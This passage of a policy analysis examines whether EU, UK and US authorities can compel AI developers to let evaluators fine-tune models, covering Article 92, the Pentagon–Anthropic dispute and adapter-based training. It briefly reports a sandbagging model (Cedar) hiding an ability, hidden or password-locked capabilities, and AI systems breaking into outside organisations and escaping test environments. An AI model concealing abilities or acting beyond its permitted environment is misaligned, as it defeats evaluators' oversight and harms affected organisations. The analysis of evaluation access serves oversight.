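The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its own tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this step to be compulsory because the answers might make deeper access unnecessary. The final regulation leaves it optional.

The Commission demands access by adopting a decision that states the purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The decision must also name the technical means and components that the provider must provide. It can also set minimum speeds, which matter because an evaluator can't run thousands of tests through a slow connection.

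The table lists the kinds of access that the regulation mentions. The right-hand column is an inference, since the regulation doesn't discuss training.

| Access a decision may include | Would it let an evaluator fine-tune the model? |
|---|---|
| The model's programming interface | Only if the interface accepts training jobs |
| Source code | Not alone, though the developer's training software would help |
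| Weights | Yes, with suitable software and enough computing power |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Yes, if the evaluator can also use the weights there |
| Inspecting and modifying the "system state" during interaction | Probably not |
| Internal access, up to the level that the provider's employees have | Yes, if those employees can train the model |

BSA objected that employee-level access could cover almost anything inside the company, whatever the evaluation was for. The final regulation partly addresses this objection by requiring access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". But providers must also remove "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

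Access to the hosting infrastructure may be hard to enforce, because the provider often doesn't own it. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, the developer cannot enter the accounts where its model runs. BSA wanted a separate procedure for the Commission to approach such hosts directly, but the final regulation doesn't create one. Lack of access to the host is a bigger problem for studying a live service than for training a copy, since the developer of a closed model normally keeps the weights on machines it can use.

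#### Logging

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk (2026) supported this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. BSA objected that without logs a provider could not check that evaluators had used its weights and code only for the stated purpose.

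Training would make logging a greater concern for both sides. With logging, the provider could see from the training files exactly which abilities the evaluators were looking for, but without it the provider would have no record of who had handled a possibly dangerous copy. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the March draft would have let the Commission have logging measures removed as well as disabled. The final text mentions only disabling them.

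#### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect the provider's secrets. A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

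The independence test also covers shared ownership, management and staff, which suggests that an expert can be an organisation. The Commission might therefore be able to appoint a national safety institute, which would give the institute access it could not demand itself.

#### Deadlines and fines

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a deadline for granting access. The Commission sets one in each decision and can extend it if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. The evaluation has no minimum length, although Uuk asked for periods that reflected each model's complexity and risk.

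A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. If *T* is the provider's worldwide annual turnover in euros, the maximum is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03 \times T,\; 15{,}000{,}000)$$

For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that would be 600 million. The limit is 15 million for companies with a turnover below 500 million.

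The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it imposes a fine. A provider willing to risk the fine could therefore delay an evaluation for some time. Neither the Act nor the regulation lets officials enter a data centre and copy the weights themselves. A penalty for each day of refusal would put more pressure on the provider, but Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft regulation mention such periodic payments without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The Commission did not add these details to the final regulation.

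### Whether access includes training

The argument that the Commission may fine-tune a model rests mainly on its access to the weights, since anyone who can use them freely can train the model. BSA objected to the draft for this reason, warning that access to weights brings "the ability to fine-tune and repurpose models", but the Commission kept weights in the final regulation. The list of access types is also open-ended, so it doesn't need to name training. Finally, developers' staff fine-tune models to test them, as OpenAI's did with gpt-oss, so access equal to theirs would seem to include training.

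The rule against obstructive constraints may help the Commission most. In the UK institute's auditing game, testers drew the wrong conclusion about the sandbagging model Cedar from prompting it, and only training it changed their minds. If the Commission suspected that a model was hiding an ability, it could cite that result to argue that a ban on training would materially impede the evaluation.

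A provider would have serious replies. Article 92 is a power to evaluate models, "not an intervention power", as BSA put it when objecting to the right to modify the system state, which it feared would let officials alter a live model. But "system state" most naturally covers temporary conditions, such as the contents of a conversation or the activity of the inner layers while the model produces an answer. Fine-tuning takes place outside any such interaction and has lasting effects, so the right may not cover it.

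The provider could also argue, sometimes correctly, that training isn't appropriate to the evaluation's objectives because a version of the model without refusals would be enough. Most of the extra danger that Wallace and colleagues found in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web.

An implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. Article 92 itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a court might decide that this does not cover training.

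On balance, the Commission has a good argument for training a separate copy of the model when it can explain why prompting would not answer its question, but a much weaker one for demanding this routinely. Until the EU's Court of Justice settles the point, the Commission should name fine-tuning in its decision instead of relying on the word "weights". The decision should also specify the model version, the training methods and the computing power that the provider must supply, and exempt this training from the provider's usual safety checks. Otherwise the provider could offer the weights on a secured machine without enough computing power to train them.

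### What the Commission could do for each aim

A test copy fits Article 92 best because the copy's only purpose is evaluation. It could show that a provider had underestimated its model's capabilities. Uuk asked the Commission to clarify that its powers cover versions without safety measures as well as the version on sale. The final regulation doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level access would normally include them. The Commission doesn't need Article 92 for an open-weight model, because it can download the weights and train them under the licence.

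The Commission cannot use this power to obtain a version of a model for government use. It may demand access only to evaluate a model, and it must state that purpose in its decision. It could not keep a tuned test copy after the evaluation to draft its letters, or pass one to a ministry for use as a chatbot. Either use would need a licence or a contract.

**The public service model** comes under Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and well-founded concern, so a test copy could supply the evidence.

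A demand to reduce a risk could force a developer to retrain its model. Suppose an evaluation showed that a chatbot gave real help with making a dangerous pathogen. The Commission could require the developer to prevent the chatbot from giving that help, and retraining might be the only dependable way to do it. But Article 93 doesn't let the Commission change the model's weights itself, so the developer would carry out any retraining, and it might be able to satisfy the Commission by adding a filter instead.

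Negotiation could produce something more specific. During a structured dialogue, a provider can offer commitments, such as retraining its model by a certain date, and the Commission can make them binding. The threat of losing the European market gives the provider a reason to make a good offer. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

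### No access decision so far

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It had mostly asked for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office.

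In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed further information requests, which followed break-ins at outside organisations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. That judgement doesn't yet meet the test in Article 92, because the test concerns information gathered under Article 91. If the companies' answers to formal requests also prove inadequate, the AI Office could go on to an evaluation.

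The Commission was still requesting information in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers such as Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

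The companies might challenge such a step. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A developer could make a similar argument against a demand to train a model it had never released.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the Commission's strongest powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted by Cornelißen). The EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Mythos 5 were not compelled, because Anthropic granted access after negotiations, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports.

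Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A unit this small could hardly run tests like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss on every leading model, so it would have to choose a few cases or hire outside experts.

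The AI Office is still working out what access outsiders should get. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Its examples of possible access include unreleased models, training data and incident records, but not permission to train a model. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Lena warns that access alone is not enough, because developers also decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose those decisions.

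### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Outside evaluators can also get access under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta had not signed it when Christoph wrote in May.

Signatories promise evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and enough time to test it. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

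Measure 3.5 of the Code also calls for signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing that follows the rules. This promise resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the measure gives evaluators no right to train the model. BSA points out that a signatory can comply without handing over weights, by providing access through a programming interface, on its premises or on secure hardware.

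The Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, which can include versions without refusals | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | None |
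| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability | On the evaluator's own data |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Also with the evaluator's own training formula |

If this matching is right, developers should let outside evaluators fine-tune a much more capable model, but need not do so for a small update. The Code doesn't make this distinction, so a company could accept the duty to give appropriate access and still refuse to allow fine-tuning. The levels may be more useful to the Commission, which could cite AL2 as evidence that specialists regard fine-tuning as a normal part of evaluating a major new model.

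Charnock and colleagues add that fine-tuning is especially valuable when users can modify the model themselves, because either its weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning. A developer that closes its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing, could argue that evaluators now have less reason to train its models. This argument partly holds for ordinary misuse but not for hidden abilities, which may matter whether or not customers can train the model.

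Deeper access also creates risks for developers, because the data and results from an evaluator's training could help attackers if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by having evaluators work through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They also suggest temporary accounts and records of who did what, though the Commission's power to switch off logging could conflict with keeping such records.

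### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute appears to have no statutory power to demand access to a model. It began in 2023 as a government task force and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gave it powers of its own, so it depends on agreements with developers. Anthropic, for example, could release Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first.

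Two other British regulators can order companies to run tests. Their powers are the closest domestic examples for a government that wanted to give the institute legal powers, though neither was written with model training in mind.

#### The competition authority

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) supervise companies with "strategic market status", meaning lasting market power in an important digital activity. The CMA can require such a company, or one it is investigating for that status, to produce information that doesn't yet exist. It can order the company to run a particular test or demonstration, or to change its usual conduct towards some or all of its users. For example, it could order a search company to change its rankings for a small share of users and report the results. A company that fails to comply without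 a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, and further daily fines.

Unlike Article 92, this power covers the service that the public uses. If a chatbot came under the regime, the CMA could in principle require its developer to offer some users a differently tuned version as an experiment. But the purpose of the change would be to produce information, and the CMA would need a reason connected with its work on digital markets, so a fear that the model could help someone make a weapon would not qualify.

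Few AI services are likely to be covered. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation included Google's AI-generated answers but left out its Gemini assistant.

#### Ofcom

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which mainly covers illegal content and the protection of children. It can require an online service to run a test and hand over the results. It can also watch remotely as the company demonstrates how its systems and algorithms work, or appoint a "skilled person" to report on the service at the company's expense. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

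The Act regulates certain kinds of online service, not AI models as such. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share AI-generated content with one another. Ofcom could require the company behind such a chatbot to ask it a set of questions about self-harm and show the answers. That would test the existing service, whereas ordering the company to train a new version would go much further.

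If Parliament gave the AI Security Institute a similar power, the developer would run the training to the institute's specification and keep the weights. This would reduce the risk of a leak and spare the institute much of the computing cost. But a developer that wanted a reassuring result could train a copy of the model badly, and the institute might not notice from the final scores. The law would therefore need to let the institute supply the training data, monitor the training and test the tuned copy itself. It should also mention fine-tuning by name, to avoid the doubt that surrounds Article 92.

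## Compelling access in the United States

The United States appears to have no federal law like Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets a regulator demand access to an AI model to evaluate it. The closest substitute is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. No order seems to have followed, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to retrain its model or hand it over for the government to train.

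### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should.

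The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two.

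On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

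The Pentagon held that the military should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that the military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

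Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

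Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

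#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied the company a fair process, and misapplied a statute that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

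The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The appeals court in Washington considered the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. Its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), left the designation in force while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing military purchases during an active conflict.

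On September 25 the same court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

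On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018, rulings for the executive did not survive there. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and there is no sign of a settlement.

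Neither court ruled on the Defense Production Act or on training. A supply-chain designation only excludes a supplier, so it doesn't give the government a model. An agency that wants to fine-tune a model can use the designation only as a threat, which the September ruling made more credible. The threat would have little effect on a developer that can do without the government's business.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

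The Act contains three powers that a government might use on an AI developer:

- Priority orders put the government's order ahead of a company's other work. For a hosted model, this means quicker access to the service that everyone else buys. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
- Compelled contracts and allocation go further. The president can make a capable company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on the conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War.
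- Information gathering lets the government demand reports and records, and inspect premises and property, when it needs them to administer the Act. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, in an order that Trump later revoked.

Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use the powers over contracts and allocation. Courts have had little chance to interpret these powers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

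Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable under the Act by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, or both. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can take just days. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer could refuse and contest the fine later.

The powers belong to the president, who delegates them to departments. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the priority system for most industrial goods, but it could not issue an order on its own authority. The powers can also be used only for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Act might therefore cover a test of a model's hacking abilities, but it would not cover a model that helps a benefits agency write letters.

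#### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. Congress seems to have extended it, but the evidence is indirect. On October 8, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, the part of the Act that funds production. The announcement alone is weak evidence of an extension, because an agency might still be able to spend money from before the deadline.

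Trump's memorandum of October 22 is better evidence that the Defense Production Act has been extended. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), the memorandum newly authorised the Pentagon to use the Act's purchasing and financial tools for oil production. Past extensions gave those tools the same expiry date as the power to compel contracts, so both are probably still in force. An agency should still find the extension itself and check its end date before relying on either.

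### Three demands the government could make

The Act's reach depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analyses the first two demands in the table. The entry on handing over the model is an inference from the statute and is less settled.

| Demand | The government's best argument | The developer's best argument | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
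| The same model on other terms | The model itself doesn't change | It sells no unrestricted version | Contested, perhaps slightly in the government's favour |
| Retraining by the developer | The Act's "services" include some development work | A retrained model is a new product | Weaker |
| Handing over the model for the government to tune | The weights already exist | It sells use of the model, not the weights | Untested, and probably weak without clearer wording from Congress |

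#### The same model on other terms

Hegseth's main demand was for Claude without Anthropic's two contractual limits. The government could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, which the allocation power's wording about conditions seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

The facts in Judge Lin's order help the government here. The usage policy for military work is purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the military uses the model. Removing the policy would not change the weights. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government.

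Winning this argument would not give the Pentagon a right to fine-tune, and any refusals that Claude had learned in training would remain.

#### Retraining by the developer

The government could order Anthropic to change what the model learned by retraining it. Rozenshtein finds this much harder to justify because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe they can force a company to make things it doesn't normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise.

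Judge Lin also found in the order that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software, but has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely. This finding supports Anthropic on this point. The government could reply that Anthropic already adapts models to agencies' needs, as it did with Claude Gov.

The Pentagon told the court that it could not trust Anthropic to supply an honest update. If the Pentagon believed that, it would have even less reason to trust a model that Anthropic retrained under threat of prosecution. It could test the retrained model, but tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

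Public bodies may not need to compel access if the developer is willing to help. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix it.

#### Handing over the model

A government that doesn't trust the developer would rather do the training itself. It could argue that it isn't asking for a new product, because the weights already exist. The Act defines "materials" to include products and the technical information that goes with using them, a definition that might cover weights. If so, the president could allocate a copy to the Pentagon on terms that allow the Pentagon to train it.

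The Pentagon may not need a new copy of Claude's weights. Claude Gov runs on systems that the military or its contractors control and that Anthropic cannot enter. If the weights are already on those systems, an order might only have to permit changes to them and require the host to cooperate. The Pentagon would still need suitable training software and people who could use it, and Anthropic's help might be hard to replace.

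The developer would first dispute the meaning of "allocate". During the Korean War, allocating meant deciding who got a scarce metal. Copying a model and changing it is a different kind of act, and weights don't run short when somebody else uses them. A developer that sells only the use of its model could also argue that the weights are an item it does not supply.

The developer could also argue from the Act's history. The original Title II let the president requisition property for national defence and pay compensation, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A court might conclude that the remaining powers over contracts and allocation don't include taking a company's property. In 1952, when Title II still existed but President Truman had not followed its procedures, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

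The power to gather information would be a weak basis for demanding a model's weights to experiment on, and it would not authorize putting a tuned version into service. The power serves the administration of the Act, and Biden used it only to require reports. An official could still try it as an alternative way to get a test copy, arguing that inspecting a model properly means training it, much as the European Commission might under Article 92.

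None of the three demands would change the public service model, because each concerns a version for the military.

The Pentagon usually gets these rights by negotiating for them when it buys a system, and in August 2025 it published a guide to doing so for military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic, which followed within five months, exposed a conflict in the Pentagon's strategy. A purchase contract that explicitly covers fine-tuning would avoid most of the uncertainty about the Act.

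### Limits from the courts and the Constitution

#### The major questions doctrine

American courts are sceptical when the executive claims a vast power under a vaguely worded law. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for such a power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

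The government can answer that the Defense Production Act exists to direct industry, so Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. This argument works well for priority orders but less well for retraining or handing over weights, because Congress had steel mills and tank factories in mind when it passed the Act. An order for one military model might seem modest enough to fall outside the doctrine, but a claim that the president may train any model he likes would invite courts to apply it.

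#### The iPhone cases

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock suspects' iPhones, which in one case meant writing special software. It relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In the best-known case, in California, the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so the higher courts never decided whether the Act allows these orders.

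The government would have a stronger position against an AI developer, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product. That concern applies directly to retraining a model, but less to handing over its weights, since the developer then builds nothing. However, the government might also need the developer's engineers to explain how to train the model.

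#### Free speech

If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, an order to remove the model's limits on weapons and surveillance could force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled whether it covers training a model.

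The government could reply that what a model writes inside a classified system is the output of a tool, and that nobody would mistake it for the company's opinion. This reply would be stronger if officials did the training themselves, because the developer would then express nothing new.

Judge Lin ruled against the government because it had acted to punish public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids even when the government could lawfully have ended the contract. An order under the Defense Production Act could fail for the same reason if it followed a similar series of angry posts, however broad the Act's wording.

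#### Paying for trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its test data on pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency publish some of a company's data and use the data to assess another company's product.

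The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so using or publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that the agency might use and publish the data and still chose to apply for permission to sell its pesticides.

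A closed model's weights would probably count as a trade secret, since their value depends on rivals not having them. A developer forced to surrender them under an emergency order would have a stronger claim to compensation than Monsanto had for its later data, because it would have accepted no such condition in advance. But the Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could seek payment afterwards, so the ruling makes a handover more expensive without necessarily preventing it.

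The price would depend on what the government did with the weights. If it kept one copy secret for its own use, the developer could still sell the model, and a fair payment might resemble a licence fee. If the weights leaked, the developer could lose nearly all of the model's commercial value. The government would have good reason to agree on security measures and a price before taking a copy.

### The June 2026 executive order

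Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access lets developers decline to participate. It calls for a "voluntary framework" under which they would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Conner's analysis.

Nothing in that account suggests a right to fine-tune. "Access" could include fine-tuning if a developer agreed, but it could equally mean sending prompts to a finished model. The framework's details might clarify this, but *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

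Thirty days would be enough for small elicitation experiments like those on password-locked models. It would be tight for something like OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, particularly if the agency first had to negotiate the training interface and safety checks.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. Anthropic reportedly offered expanded early access to get that month's export controls on two of its models lifted. Conner describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. An agency with that much influence might be able to negotiate permission to train a test copy, but this would be a concession by one developer and would give the agency no legal right to train the next model.

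### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that lets the government demand model weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such a law in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

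Developers of those models would have to take part and, on request, provide materials that could include the code, training data and weights. They could not release a model without complying. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, far more than the Defense Production Act's maximum fine, and would not depend on a claim about national defence.

As introduced, the bill covers testing and evaluation but gives no express right to train the model. It calls for tests that match the techniques real attackers would use, and an attacker who had the weights would probably fine-tune the model. The department could therefore reasonably argue that it may fine-tune copies for testing, but it would have no argument for turning the model into a government chatbot.

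The bill could also weaken a developer's claim for compensation. Under *Monsanto*, a company that knowingly hands over secrets in return for permission to sell a product may have nothing to claim. Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers give up part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit. The cost of the programme would depend a good deal on whether permission to sell an advanced AI model counts as such a benefit, as it did for pesticides.

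The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A new version could remove the main doubt by stating that the department may fine-tune a model for evaluation and specifying who must supply the computing power and when officials must delete the copy.

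## Choosing a technical setting for the training

A public body with the right to train a model still has to decide where to train it and who will run the computers. It could use a managed fine-tuning service, write its own training program for a model on a host's machines, send staff to the developer's premises, work inside a hardware-protected enclave, or hold a copy of the weights in a government facility. These settings differ in what each side has to reveal to the other, and only some have worked with very large models.

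### How an adapter splits a tuned model in two

Adapters allow the host to keep a model while an outsider keeps the changes to it. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers, *x*, into another list, *y*. An adapter leaves the original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

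If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67.1 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, while *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The adapter's share of the original is

$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}192 \times 16}{8{,}192 \times 8{,}192} = \frac{262{,}144}{67{,}108{,}864} \approx 0.39\%$$

Training changes only those 262,144 numbers. They form two matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*, so the adapter can adjust all 67.1 million entries, but only by combining 16 patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

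The table shows the saving for a whole model with 1,000 such matrices, assuming 2 bytes of storage per weight and a common training method that needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight it changes. It leaves out the memory for intermediate results.

| | All the original weights | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 67.1 billion | 262 million |
| Storage | 134 gigabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
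| Memory for training | 1,074 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes, plus 134 to hold the original |

The host can load the original model once and add a public body's adapter whenever that body uses it. The body can store its half-gigabyte adapter file anywhere, but the file can't run on its own. Without *W*, the body could calculate only the small correction *BAx*, and it wouldn't have the right *x* either, because each matrix's input comes from the layers before it. An adapter also fits only the version of the model it was trained on. The next version may have matrices of a different size, and even if the sizes match, the old correction may not work with the new weights.

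The host has to load the adapter to run it, so the host can also copy it. The adapter reveals the sizes of the matrices it modifies and often the number of layers, details that developers of closed models tend to keep secret. A developer might therefore refuse to let the adapter file leave its servers.

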